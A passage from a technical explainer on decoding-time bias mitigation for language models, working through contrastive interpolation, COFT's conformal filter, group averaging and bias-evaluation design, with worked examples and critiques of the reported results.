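COFT's example of the Latino driver whom police stopped for a broken taillight shows the rule at work. "The Latino driver" had a probability of 0.38 in the original run and 0.05 in the masked run, and "the driver" had 0.22 and 0.34. The odds of "the driver" against "the Latino driver" are then:

| γ | Calculation | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 / 0.38 | 0.58 |
| 0.6 | 0.58^0.4 × 6.8^0.6 | 2.5 |
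| 1 | 0.34 / 0.05 | 6.8 |
| 1.5 | 0.58^(−0.5) × 6.8^1.5 | about 23 |

Each increase of 0.1 in γ multiplies the odds by about 1.28. They pass 1 at γ = 0.22, so above that value greedy decoding chooses "the driver". (The example treats each phrase as a single token. A real model would write "the" first and then choose between "Latino" and "driver".)

Both phrases name the same person, so the correction changes the description but not the answer. It is reasonable to care about whether to repeat the driver's ethnicity, particularly in a police summary. But the example doesn't show that the model treated a Latino driver differently from anyone else. To test that, one would have to ask a question whose answer could vary with ethnicity, such as whether the driver got a ticket or a warning, and compare the answer with the one for a white driver.

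The fall from 0.38 to 0.05 may come from repetition rather than a stereotype. Models often repeat the wording of a question in their answers, and the masked run has no "Latino" to repeat. The rule doesn't distinguish this from bias, so it penalises any word that the model gets only from the original prompt.

Moving toward a neutral prompt also makes people's names less likely if that prompt masks them. Suppose the first word of a summary is "Maria" with probability 0.90 in the original run and 0.001 in the masked run, while "The" has probabilities of 0.05 and 0.90. At γ = 0.6, the probability of "Maria" falls to about 0.04 (counting all other words as a single alternative). For a summary of care notes, it would be simpler to generate the text from the neutral prompt and put the name back afterwards.

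The explanation matters more than the answer in this example. Fayyazi and colleagues report that ordinary decoding continues with "because he looked suspicious", while COFT attributes the ticket to the broken taillight. The correction replaces an unsupported claim about the driver with the reason given in the prompt. Fayyazi and colleagues don't list the probabilities behind this change, and COFT also filters the tokens, so it is unclear how much the rule contributed.

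### Contextual Contrast Decoding

Xia applied the rule to stereotyped context as Contextual Contrast Decoding, also called the Static method. The neutral prompt is the original prompt without the context. To keep the output fluent, the program chooses only among the 20 tokens that rank highest in the original run.

A second method, Dynamic, tries to correct only those tokens whose meaning is related to the context. It works as follows:

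1. Compare the two runs layer by layer, starting at layer 15, and find the layer where their predictions differ most.
2. Take the model's internal activations for the context at that layer and average them. The result is a list of numbers that should represent what the context is about.
3. For each of the 20 candidate tokens, compute the cosine similarity r between the token and this average. It is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.
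4. Compute: corrected logit = original logit − γ × r × (original logit − neutral logit).

Each token therefore has its own contrast strength, γ × r. When r is 0.2, a γ of 5 has the same effect on a token as a γ of 1 in the Static method, which is why the two methods need such different settings.

Multiplying by r also lets an otherwise meaningless offset between the two runs' logits change the output. Adding the same number to all the logits in one run normally makes no difference, because softmax cancels it, but in Dynamic each token receives a different multiple of that number. Converting both sets of logits to log-probabilities first would remove this dependence.

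For the main test, Xia converted 2,224 StereoSet items into multiple-choice questions with a stereotyped answer, its opposite and an unrelated answer. The table gives the percentage of each choice:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: stereotype | opposite | unrelated | Qwen2.5-7B: stereotype | opposite | unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With context | 61.5 | 36.5 | 1.7 | 63.2 | 34.9 | 1.9 |
| Without context | 18.5 | 77.3 | 4.2 | 16.8 | 79.5 | 3.7 |
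| Static, γ = 0.5 | 52.6 | 44.9 | 2.4 | 54.1 | 43.7 | 2.2 |
| Static, γ = 1 | 31.7 | 58.3 | 9.6 | 33.4 | 56.8 | 9.8 |
| Static, γ = 1.5 | 20.1 | 63.3 | 15.1 | 21.9 | 61.9 | 16.2 |
| Static, γ = 2 | 16.5 | 61.4 | 19.5 | 18.0 | 60.3 | 21.7 |
| Dynamic, γ = 1 | 54.0 | 44.1 | 1.7 | 55.7 | 42.9 | 1.5 |
| Dynamic, γ = 5 | 23.4 | 68.4 | 7.6 | 19.3 | 70.0 | 10.7 |
| Dynamic, γ = 10 | 18.8 | 64.6 | 15.5 | 15.4 | 66.1 | 18.4 |
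| Dynamic, γ = 20 | 16.6 | 57.6 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 59.0 | 27.1 |

The remaining outputs, at most 2.6% in any row, were not valid answers.

The Static results at γ = 1 don't fit the formula. At that setting, the corrected logits equal those for the prompt without context. The limit to 20 tokens should hardly matter, since the prompt lists the three options, so their letters will almost always be among the top 20. Llama should therefore have chosen the stereotype about 18.5% of the time, but the actual rate was 31.7%. Qwen shows a similar discrepancy.

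The paper doesn't explain this. Perhaps the program drew the corrected answers at random but took the most probable answer in the runs without correction. Random draws would make the less likely answers more common, and both the stereotyped and the unrelated answers are indeed more frequent than without the context. Whatever the cause, it may affect the other rows too. A good first test of any implementation of the rule is to turn off the token limit and use greedy decoding. The output should then match the original prompt's at γ = 0 and the neutral prompt's at γ = 1.

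Unrelated answers also become much more common as γ rises. Overshooting would be expected to cause this when γ is above 1. For example, suppose the three answers have probabilities of 0.60, 0.399 and 0.001 with the context and 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10 without it. The context makes the unrelated answer a hundred times less likely, so at γ = 2 the rule makes it a hundred times more likely than it was without the context, before rescaling. After rescaling, its probability is 0.89. Overshooting can't explain the increase at γ = 1, which is part of the unexplained mismatch.

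Deleting the context worked better than either method at getting the opposite of the stereotype. Llama chose that answer 77.3% of the time without the context, compared with at most 63.3% with Static and 68.4% with Dynamic. It also gave fewer unrelated answers without the context than at the Static and Dynamic settings that reduced stereotyped choices most. The two methods produced fewer stereotyped choices than deletion only at high γ, where either at least a fifth of Llama's answers were unrelated or the rate of stereotyped choices was just two percentage points lower.

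An ideal model on StereoSet, however, would choose the stereotype and its opposite equally often, and deleting the context takes Llama further from that even split. Static at γ = 0.5 brought the stereotype's share of these two choices to 54%, with almost no increase in unrelated answers. The mildest correction is therefore the best by this standard, but Xia recommends much stronger ones. The choice of γ depends on whether the goal is an even split or as few stereotyped answers as possible.

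Dynamic did better than Static at moderate settings. At γ = 5, Llama chose the stereotype 23.4% of the time and an unrelated answer 7.6% of the time, while Static at γ = 1 had more of both. At higher settings the difference nearly vanished. The gain may not come from the meaning of the tokens, because the models answer with a letter, and "A" has no obvious connection with a stereotype. In the paper's description, the stereotyped answer is always labelled A and there is no mention of shuffling the options, so a preference for certain letters could influence the results.

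Dynamic reduced stereotyped choices by 62 to 70% only on StereoSet, though Xia gives this range for all datasets. On Winogender, a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns, the rate fell from 68.1% to 51.7%, a reduction of 24%. On BBQ it fell from 72.4% to 55.6%, a reduction of 23%. Static lowered the rate to 54.3% on Winogender and 58.9% on BBQ. Xia gives no results for deleting the context on either dataset, so the most important comparison is missing.

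### When a partial correction beats the neutral prompt

Using the neutral prompt alone needs only one run of the model and works with any commercial service, so comparing two prompts is worthwhile only if it gives better results.

It can do so if the removed text contains information that the answer needs. Suppose a 78-year-old wants to take up exercise and learn to program, and asks a model for advice. The person's age is a good reason to suggest walking rather than sprinting. It is a bad reason to recommend a course on using a mouse rather than one on Python. If the program removes the age, both effects disappear. With γ between 0 and 1, the first may survive:

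| Comparison | Original log-odds | Neutral log-odds | Corrected log-odds at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "walking" against "sprinting" | 3.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| "mouse" against "Python" | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

With greedy decoding, the original prompt leads to "walking" and "mouse", the neutral prompt to "sprinting" and "Python", and the partial correction to "walking" and "Python". In general, if the original log-odds are positive and the neutral log-odds are negative, the choice changes at

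γ = original log-odds / (original log-odds − neutral log-odds)

This is 0.75 for the type of exercise and 0.25 for the course, so any γ between these values gives the desired answer.

The numbers in this example are invented so that some setting of the correction gives the right answer to both parts. If the stereotype had the stronger effect, the correction would remove the useful information first, and no setting would work for both. Even with these numbers, the correction lowers the probability of "walking" against "sprinting" from 0.95 to 0.73, so a model that samples its answers randomly would recommend sprinting about a quarter of the time.

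A single γ can't weaken the two effects by different amounts. Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, addressed the same problem in context-aware decoding, where the usual comparison prompt leaves out both a passage and the instruction to answer from it. They used one comparison prompt that replaced the passage and another that replaced the instruction, and gave each comparison its own strength. On six models, context-aware decoding raised scores by 7.8 percentage points on passages that contradicted what the model had memorised, but lowered them by 2.1 points on ordinary passages. With separate strengths, scores rose by 7.2 and 0.8 points, respectively.

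The same idea could help with the job applicant from the earlier example whose name and hobby both suggest a gender:

corrected logit = original − γ₁ × (original − version without the name) − γ₂ × (original − version without the hobby)

When hiring a netball coach, for instance, a recruiter could remove most of the name's influence and leave more of the hobby's. Lee and colleagues tested their method on factual answers, not bias, so this use is untested. The method also took 3.1 times as long as ordinary generation, and it can only separate effects that come from different words. It couldn't separate the good and bad effects in the example of the 78-year-old, because both come from the age.

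Evidence that the partial correction beats the neutral prompt is limited. Fayyazi and colleagues tested Mistral-7B-Instruct on StereoSet and BBQ and found less bias with COFT than with masking alone. COFT keeps γ at or below 1, so the rule can't push the relative odds of two tokens past their value under the masked prompt. The further reduction may come from COFT's token filter, or from a measure on which an intermediate value is best, such as StereoSet's, where the ideal is an even split.

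To choose γ, Fayyazi and colleagues tried a range of values on a small validation set and plotted bias against accuracy on ordinary tasks. They then took the smallest value close to the point where further increases bring little benefit. This gave 0.60 for four models and 0.55 for the other two. However, another table gives average selected values of 0.41 and 0.39 for two of the models that had 0.60, so their results don't provide a reliable default. The validation set should include questions that require the attribute, because otherwise it can't show what is lost as γ rises.

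### Averaging over groups

Instead of removing a person's group, a program can run the model on a version for each group and average the logits:

corrected logit = (logit for group 1 + logit for group 2 + … + logit for group k) / k

For two groups, averaging over the groups is the same as using the rule above with γ = 0.5 and a swapped prompt in place of the neutral one. The average doesn't depend on which group the person belongs to, since a man's prompt and a woman's prompt produce the same pair of versions. In the loan example, both applicants would get a probability of 0.67. With a neutral prompt, only γ = 1 makes the two results equal.

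Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding*, used this idea for models that answer questions about images. Editing a photograph to change someone's gender is slow and may alter other details, so they change the model's internal representation of the image, a form of activation steering. The procedure is:

1. **Learn a direction for each pair of groups.** Collect 1,000 portraits per group and train a simple classifier on the model's representations of them. The classifier's weights show in which direction the representations of, say, men and women differ.
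2. **Create the other versions.** Move the representation of the user's image along this direction, away from the person's own group. For race, with the four groups white, Black, Asian and Indian, this produces three additional versions.
3. **Find the layer with the most disagreement.** At each new token, turn the internal state of several middle and late layers into next-token predictions. Choose the layer where the versions differ most.
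4. **Average the logits at that layer.** Each token's logits get weights that depend on how uncertain each version is about the token.
5. **Choose the next token.** Allow only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability in the original version, and skip the later layers.

The weights in step 4 are close to equal. The uncertainty about a token with probability p is −p × log(p), which is never more than 0.37, so with two versions and the standard setting, each weight lies between 0.41 and 0.59. This probably explains why changing the setting from 0.25 to 4 barely affected the results, with bias between 7.9% and 8.0%. (The paper calls this setting γ, but it isn't the contrast strength.) The authors intend the weights to favour tokens that are likely under a version, but the weights don't simply do this, because the uncertainty is also low for tokens that are almost impossible.

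The main test, GenderBias-VL, shows a model a picture of someone at work and asks which of two occupations the person has. Bias is the change in the answer's probability when only the person's gender in the picture changes:

| Model | Bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 23.2% → 7.9% | 68.5% → 68.9% |
| Qwen3-VL | 15.7% → 4.1% | 77.7% → 76.0% |
| InternVL2 | 16.2% → 9.1% | 76.1% → 78.8% |

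Bias fell by 61% on average. Asking the model to explain possible biases before answering also reduced bias, to 13.6% for LLaVA-1.5, but that model's accuracy dropped to 62.1%. Self-Debias had no effect on LLaVA-1.5. Xiao and colleagues tuned the amount of steering on a tenth of each test set but ran the other methods with their original settings, which gives their own method an advantage.

In an example with a legal secretary, the probability of the right occupation was 94% for one picture and 77% for the version with the other gender. After the correction, the probabilities were 76% and 82%, so the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 but reversed direction. They would be almost the same if the steered versions matched real pictures of the other gender, so steering only approximately swaps the gender. Stronger steering didn't always reduce bias. On LLaVA-1.5, raising the strength from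 1 to 3 lowered bias by 2.6 percentage points, but raising it further to 9 increased bias by 2.8 points.

Most of the improvement came from the averaging. LLaVA-1.5's bias was 11.1% when the program averaged at the final layer. Choosing the layer with the most disagreement instead lowered it to 7.9%.

On ModSCAN, a test in which models match words to faces of people from four racial groups, bias fell by 48% on average. For the word "terrorist", LLaVA-1.5 originally chose a Black person's face 39% of the time and a white person's 12% of the time. After the correction, it chose them 29% and 25% of the time. This counts as a success on the test, but a better model would decline to choose, because no one's face is evidence of terrorism.

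In descriptions of 700 photographs, the average difference in positive tone between descriptions of men and women fell from 1.9% to 0.7%. In one description of a female chief executive, words about her professionalism replaced "attractive". But the description of her clothes also changed from a brown jacket to a pink and white outfit, so at least one version is wrong. Tests of general ability would probably not detect such errors. Accuracy on one of these tests, MMBench, fell by 0.9 percentage points on average.

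With the method, LLaVA-1.5 took 7.8 seconds to generate 128 tokens, compared with 5.5 seconds without it and 12.1 with Self-Debias. The method requires full access to the model's internals, although averaging over text prompts would require only the model's probabilities.

### Averaging compared with masking

Averaging over groups avoids two weaknesses of masking. Each version is ordinary text about a specific person, with no placeholder that could distort the model's predictions. Each group also counts equally, however often it appears in the corpus. In the earlier example of a corpus with more men than women, the neutral prompt gave "engineer" a probability of 0.258, whereas the geometric mean of the two groups' probabilities would be about 0.19.

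Averaging over groups with equal weights requires a list of groups, while masking the prompt does not. Xiao and colleagues use two genders and four races, so the average includes no version of the prompt for people who belong to none of these groups.

Averaging logits can also produce words that no version favours. Suppose the next word in a sentence about a nurse is a pronoun:

| Word | Version with a man | Version with a woman | Average of logits | Average of probabilities |
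|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.405 |
| she | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.405 |
| they | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.19 |

"They" becomes the most likely word because the geometric mean strongly penalises any word that is improbable in one version. This may be welcome for a pronoun, but it is dangerous when the attribute matters. If a model suggests a pregnancy test with a probability of 0.30 for a woman with abdominal pain and 0.0001 for a man, averaging the logits gives a probability below 0.01. Averaging the probabilities would give 0.15, and a masked prompt about "a person" might give something similar. None of these is right for the woman, but averaging the logits almost guarantees that the advice leaves out the test.

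The choice between a masked prompt and an average over groups can also depend on compute. Comparing the original prompt with a masked one takes two model runs per token, no matter how many attributes the program masks, while averaging over every combination of two genders and four races takes eight.

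## Limiting the choice to tokens plausible under both prompts

Subtracting one set of predictions from another can favour a token that makes no sense in the text, like the one in the earlier example that was improbable under both of PromptCD's prompts. Setting γ above 1, which moves past the neutral prompt's predictions, carries the same risk.

*Contrastive Decoding*, by Li and colleagues, reports a case in which subtraction ranked the token "NetMessage" first where "1961" would have been a sensible continuation. The large model gave "NetMessage" a probability of only 3 in a billion, but the small model gave it far less. Subtraction can also rank an obvious token too low. If "unicorn" is split into the tokens "unic" and "orn", both models give "orn" a probability of about 0.99 after "unic". The difference is almost zero, so "orn" ranks below bad continuations.

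The danger is smaller when γ is between 0 and 1, because the corrected odds between two tokens lie between their odds in the two runs. But a word that only one prompt supports can still be sampled. For example, if a placeholder confuses the model and raises the probability of "sorry" from 0.001 in the original run to 0.30 in the neutral run, the corrected probability at γ = 0.6 is at least 0.03.

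### Simple limits

The simplest safeguard is to shortlist tokens before correcting anything, as Xia does with the top 20 from the original run. Li and colleagues instead allow every token with at least a tenth of the top token's probability. *LoopCD* (2026), which contrasts predictions within one model to improve its reasoning, uses the same kind of limit. This relative limit adapts to the text. After "unic", it allows only "orn", whereas a list of 20 also includes 19 wrong tokens.

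Both shortlists come from the original prompt, so they can preserve a strong bias. If a stereotype pushes "engineer" down to 30th place for a woman, the word isn't among Xia's 20 tokens, and no value of γ can restore it. A shortlist also excludes only tokens that don't fit the text, so it couldn't keep unrelated answers out of Xia's multiple-choice test.

The limit can also improve results without the contrast. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) examined three methods meant to stop models from describing objects that aren't in an image. Most of the improvement in captions came from the limit, which made random sampling behave more like greedy decoding. When the researchers replaced the contrast with random noise of similar size and kept the limit, the scores stayed the same or improved. A test of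 a bias correction should therefore include two controls: the limit without the correction, and greedy decoding from the original prompt.

### Split conformal prediction

The cutoffs of twenty tokens and a tenth of the top probability are both arbitrary. COFT instead uses split conformal prediction to set a cutoff from examples with known answers. "Split" means these calibration examples are separate from the data used to build or tune the system.

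Suppose we want a list of candidate tokens that contains the real next token at least 80% of the time, so we accept an error rate α of 0.20 (unrelated to the α in Fair-CCD). We have nine texts for calibration.

1. For each text, stop at some point and record the probability that the model gives to the token that really comes next. Say these are 0.62, 0.55, 0.41, 0.33, 0.28, 0.19, 0.12, 0.07 and 0.02.
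2. Subtract each from 1 to get a score, so that surprising tokens score high. The scores run from 0.38 to 0.98.
3. Multiply 1 − α by the number of texts plus one, and round up. Here this is 0.80 × 10 = 8, so take the eighth-smallest score, which is 0.93.
4. In a new text, permit every token with a score of at most 0.93, which means a probability of at least 0.07.

This works because the real next token in the new text also has a score, making ten in all. If the ten texts are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth, so it is among the lowest eight 80% of the time. This holds even if the model is poor, because a worse model gets a lower cutoff and longer lists.

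The length of the list matters because a list of all tokens would always contain the right one. In *Conformal Nucleus Sampling* (2023), Ravfogel, Goldberg and Goldberger applied the idea to nucleus sampling, which draws from the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. They found that OPT, a family of open models from Meta, was overconfident, so the real next word was in the set less often than the total implied. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors* (2024) reports a translation test in which ordinary nucleus sampling achieved most of its coverage with sets of 60,000 to 80,000 tokens, which contain the right word but hardly restrict the choice.

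### COFT's filter

After masking the prompt and interpolating between the two runs, COFT gives each token the score

score = 1 − min(corrected probability, masked probability)

Calibration turns these scores into a probability cutoff, τ. A token passes if its probability is at least τ in both the corrected and the masked distributions. The program then samples from the tokens that passed, using their corrected probabilities. If none passed, it takes the token with the highest corrected probability.

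Fayyazi and colleagues set aside 10 to 15% of each dataset for calibration and used α = 0.10 in their main tests. They set a separate cutoff for each position in the answer, or for each group of eight positions where answer lengths vary.

They apply the filter to the earlier sentence "The nurse finished rounds and then he prepared the reports", with "he" masked in the second version. The cutoff is 0.06 and γ is 0.6. These are the leading candidates for the next token:

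| Token | Original | Masked | Corrected | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full stop | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.47 | yes |
| and | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.19 | yes |
| before | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.06 | no |
| (end of text) | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.08 | yes |
| comma | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.06 | yes |
| because | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | no |

The filter rejects "before" and "because", which have nothing to do with gender. Greedy decoding ends the sentence with a full stop, as it would have done without COFT. If the text continues with "and" instead, the candidates are:

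| Token | Original | Masked | Corrected | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.13 | yes |
| they | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.22 | yes |
| the | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.12 | yes |
| she | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.06 | yes |
| then | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 | yes |
| nobody | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | no |

All three pronouns pass the filter, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The interpolation alone puts "they" ahead of "he". The filter reverses part of the change, because removing the less likely tokens raises the probabilities of those that remain. After rescaling, "he" is back at its original probability of 0.22, though "they" has risen to 0.37.

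In the traffic stop example, the filter excludes "the Latino driver", which has a corrected probability of 0.12 but a masked probability of 0.05, just below the cutoff. "No one", "the officer" and "the other car" all pass. Both ways of naming the driver are right, so removing one lowers the share of right answers among the listed candidates from 58% to 53%.

More generally, the filter excludes any word that the model can predict only from text that the neutral prompt masks. In the earlier summary example, interpolation made the name "Maria" unlikely, and the filter would rule it out completely. It would also exclude a pregnancy test if the model rarely suggested one for "a person".

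### What the guarantee covers

If the filter is used under conditions similar to those it was calibrated under, the permitted set at each step is guaranteed to contain the reference next token (the one treated as correct in the comparison text) with probability at least 1 − α. At α = 0.10, the filter therefore excludes this token at most one time in ten on average.

This guarantee limits how much the filter removes, but it doesn't require the filter to remove anything biased, so a filter that permitted the whole vocabulary would satisfy it. If the reference text explains that a driver got a ticket "because he looked suspicious", those words count as correct and the guarantee covers them.

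The probability is also an average over all prompts. Suppose 80% of the prompts are about men and 20% are about women. Coverage of 95% for the men's prompts and 70% for the women's would give 90% overall. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups*, criticise average guarantees for this reason and aim for coverage within subgroups. Guldogan, Sarna and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction*, point out that conformal prediction doesn't ensure counterfactual fairness either. They address this by making the scores symmetric across the possible values of the protected attribute.

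To make the calibration texts like those produced in use, Fayyazi and colleagues require COFT itself to write their beginnings, with the same filter and sampling settings. This is awkward because the filter needs a cutoff before COFT can write those beginnings, and recalibrating the cutoff changes what COFT writes. A beginning written by COFT also has no human continuation, so someone has to decide where the reference token comes from.

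If the prompts change after calibration, coverage can fall. It is still at least 1 − ρα, where ρ is the largest factor by which any kind of prompt is more common in use than in calibration. Fayyazi and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-2-13B with a target of 90%. Coverage was 91% on similar prompts, 88% on prompts in a different style (estimated ρ of 1.3) and 87% on different topics (estimated ρ of 1.4). The gap between groups in their fairness measure was 0.06, 0.07 and 0.08, respectively.

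For a whole answer, the guarantee is much weaker. The chance of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the chances at each step, so for T tokens the bound is

probability that every reference token is permitted ≥ 1 − T × α

At α = 0.10, this bound reaches zero after ten tokens. At 256 tokens, the paper's usual maximum, it is −24.6 and so guarantees nothing. Whole-answer coverage of 95% would require α = 0.05 / 256, or about 0.0002. Calibrating each cutoff would then take at least 5,119 examples, because with fewer, the rank in step 3 would exceed the number of scores. The cutoff would probably be so low that the filter would exclude very few tokens.

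Fayyazi and colleagues acknowledge that this bound is loose and suggest calibrating on whole answers instead, using the worst score in each answer as that answer's score. This would give a real guarantee for the whole answer, but the cutoff would also be low because a long text usually contains at least one surprising word.

They also prove a bound on how far the corrected distribution can differ from the masked one within the permitted set. They measure the difference as the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, so it can't exceed 1. For the pronoun step above, the actual difference is about 0.07, while the bound, calculated from the rounded probabilities, is about 1.3. The bound therefore gives no information in the paper's own example.

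### Results

The main tests covered six models. These are the results for LLaMA-2-13B, averaged over three runs:

| Measure | No correction | Subtracting a bias-eliciting prompt | Conformal filter on one prompt | COFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet bias | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| BBQ, biased answers | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| BOLD, toxicity | 0.123 | 0.105 | 0.094 | 0.079 |
| Utrecht, hiring gap | 0.184 | 0.153 | 0.141 | 0.118 |
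| COMPAS, gap | 0.161 | 0.147 | 0.136 | 0.119 |
| CrowS-Pairs "accuracy" | 58.7% | 60.1% | 61.3% | 63.5% |
| GSM8K, maths accuracy | 47.9% | 47.1% | 47.6% | 47.5% |

In BOLD, models continue texts about people from different groups, and Utrecht is a dataset about hiring. COFT did best on every measure of bias, as Fayyazi and colleagues define them. Accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points on each of three other tests, which cover science questions and everyday reasoning. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the rate of biased answers on BBQ fell from 0.24 to 0.12.

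On CrowS-Pairs, COFT moved the model from 58.7% to 63.5%, which is further from the ideal of 50% whichever sentence of each pair one counts. Fayyazi and colleagues treat this as an improvement because they subtract the usual score from 100 and take higher values as better.

In a test on longer texts, the same model wrote summaries and long answers. The rate of toxic output fell by more than half on all three tasks, for example from 5.1% to 2.2% on news summaries. Each quality score fell by 0.6 points.

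To separate the filter from the interpolation, they removed or changed one part at a time on LLaMA-2-13B:

| Version | Average bias | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full COFT | 0.129 | 68.0% |
| Interpolation only | 0.149 | 67.9% |
| Interpolation, filter on the original prompt only | 0.158 | 68.1% |
| Filter only | 0.171 | 68.2% |

The interpolation reduces bias more than the filter does. Adding the interpolation to the filter lowers average bias by 0.042, while adding the filter to the interpolation lowers it by 0.020. A filter based only on the original prompt gives slightly worse results than no filter. This is some evidence that the filter helps because it also uses the masked prompt, not just because it narrows the choice of tokens, although a test with greedy decoding would be more direct.

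Nearly all of COFT's roughly 10% overhead must come from running the model a second time, since comparing probabilities with a cutoff takes very little computation. On LLaMA-2-13B, COFT also used 0.8 GB more memory. In the BBQ test that combined gender and race, the overhead was 20% instead of 10% when attributes were masked one at a time. None of these figures includes calibration.

### The tuned comparison

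In the main tests, Fayyazi and colleagues chose COFT's settings on validation data but ran the other methods with their recommended ones. They therefore added a comparison on Bias in Bios, the dataset of short biographies, using LLaMA-2-7B. They tried several settings of each adjustable method and reported the best one that kept the loss of accuracy within a limit of 5%:

| Method | What they tuned | Bias | Accuracy |
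|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | 0.42 | 84.1% |
| Neutral rewriting | nothing | 0.28 | 82.5% |
| Contrastive decoding | strength | 0.22 | 80.1% |
| Activation steering | strength | 0.15 | 79.4% |
| COFT | γ and α | 0.11 | 83.2% |

COFT has less bias and higher accuracy than the other three methods. Gentler steering might have preserved some accuracy, but it would presumably also have left more bias, so the choice of steering strength probably doesn't explain COFT's lead over steering. The comparison covers one dataset and one 7-billion-parameter model from 2023. It doesn't include the masked prompt on its own, which would show whether the second run was worth the extra computation.

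### Figures that disagree

Several of the paper's numbers don't match each other:

| Quantity | One figure | Another figure |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B, filter only: average bias | 0.171 | 0.196 |
| LLaMA-2-13B, filter only: average accuracy | 68.2% | 67.0% |
| LLaMA-2-13B: chosen γ | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct with COFT: average accuracy | 74.5% | 70.5% |
| Reduction in BBQ bias compared with the one-prompt filter | 34–41% | 26–29% |

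The last two figures in the right-hand column are calculated from the paper's individual results, and the others are as published. The first two discrepancies affect the ablation. Depending on which figures are right, adding the interpolation to the filter lowers bias by 0.042 or 0.067, and either lowers accuracy by 0.2 percentage points or raises it by 1 point. The smaller γ is an average over nine datasets, and the chosen value hardly varied among them, so rounding or a single unusual dataset can't explain the difference.

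A more serious problem is that the permitted sets are reported to be far larger than the 0.06 cutoff in the worked examples would allow. Probabilities add up to 1, so at most 16 tokens can have a probability of 0.06 or more. Yet at α = 0.10 the reported sets contain 10.5% of the vocabulary on average. For LLaMA-2, which has 32,000 tokens, that would be about 3,400 tokens and would require a cutoff below 0.0003, which "The Latino driver" would pass easily. Cutoffs vary with position, so a few may be as high as 0.06, but then the filter in the worked examples is unusually strict.

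The set sizes also change in the wrong direction. A smaller α should permit more tokens. In the example with nine texts, reducing α from 0.20 to 0.10 would lower the cutoff from 0.07 to 0.02. But in the paper, the sets shrink from 17.9% of the vocabulary at α = 0.20 to 5.0% at α = 0.02.

Fayyazi and colleagues report that no token passes in 0.4 to 0.9% of steps, depending on the dataset. They also report that this happens in 0.3 to 0.8% of prompts, a lower share than that of steps on every dataset. If all answers were equally long, this would be impossible, because a prompt counts as soon as one of its steps is affected. It could happen only if the affected answers were longer than average and had, on average, more steps without a permitted token than an average answer has steps in total.

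These discrepancies make it hard to tell how strict the filter was and how much it contributed, but they don't show that COFT fails to reduce bias.

### Code and replication

Fayyazi and colleagues have released their code, but no one appears to have independently replicated COFT yet. Other researchers have replicated FACTER, an earlier method by the same three researchers that makes recommendations fairer. FACTER uses a conformal threshold to flag recommendations that differ too much between similar users from different groups. It then adds instructions to the prompt, such as to avoid recommending romance films to women just because they are women.

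López-Feliu, van Loo and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the method in *Reproducing FACTER* and tested it on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The number of flagged recommendations fell, as in the original study, but it didn't fall consistently when they kept the threshold fixed. FACTER raises its threshold after every violation, so later recommendations are less likely to count as violations even if they are no fairer. For example, a violation with a score of 0.90 raises the threshold from 0.50 to 0.52. When the models had to rank a fixed list of films, a constant instruction to be fair worked about as well as FACTER's changing ones. The researchers also found differences between the original paper and its code, and they describe their work as a best effort rather than a final verdict.

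COFT doesn't have this problem because its cutoffs stay fixed during use. A replication could quickly settle the question of set size by recording the cutoff and the number of permitted tokens at each step. It should also run the masked prompt alone with greedy decoding, which needs neither calibration nor a second run.

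## Testing whether the bias has fallen

A correction can lower a bias score without making the model fairer, for instance by making it guess or refuse more often. A good test therefore also measures what the model can still do, and compares the correction with alternatives that need less computation.

### The test in order

Take a program that reads job applications and answers "yes" or "no" to inviting the applicant for an interview. The tester first fixes γ and all other settings on separate data, and then takes these steps:

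1. **Compare matched prompts.** Make two versions of each application that differ only in the stated gender. Use the complete prompt planned for real use, including any company information. Run both versions with and without the correction.
2. **Repeat with proxies.** Remove the stated gender and suggest it through a first name, hobby or college. The framework in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting* (2025) can write such versions automatically. A correction that masks "she" but not "netball" may pass the first step and fail here.
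3. **Ask questions for which the attribute matters.** The corrected model should still recognise that maternity leave explains a year without work.
4. **Test general ability.** Use ordinary tests of reading, reasoning and maths with the correction switched on. Also read some of the longer answers, because multiple-choice tests miss wrong names and pronouns.
5. **Run the neutral prompt alone.** Put it through the same steps, without the original prompt. A plain instruction not to discriminate is another cheap baseline.

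If both versions of an application have the same neutral prompt, the fifth step gives a gap of zero on the first test, at least with greedy decoding. The second run is justified only if the correction leaves an acceptably small gap and does better on the third or fourth step.

### Gaps in decisions

The simplest measure is the gap in favourable decisions:

gap = share of men who get "yes" − share of women who get "yes"

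It can be zero even if the model makes more mistakes about women. Suppose half the applicants of each gender are qualified. The model invites 90% of the qualified men and 10% of the unqualified men, but 80% of the qualified women and 20% of the unqualified women. Half of each group gets an interview, yet a qualified woman is twice as likely as a qualified man to miss out. Where the right answers are known, the tester should therefore compute two more gaps:

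gap in wrong rejections = share of qualified women who get "no" − share of qualified men who get "no"

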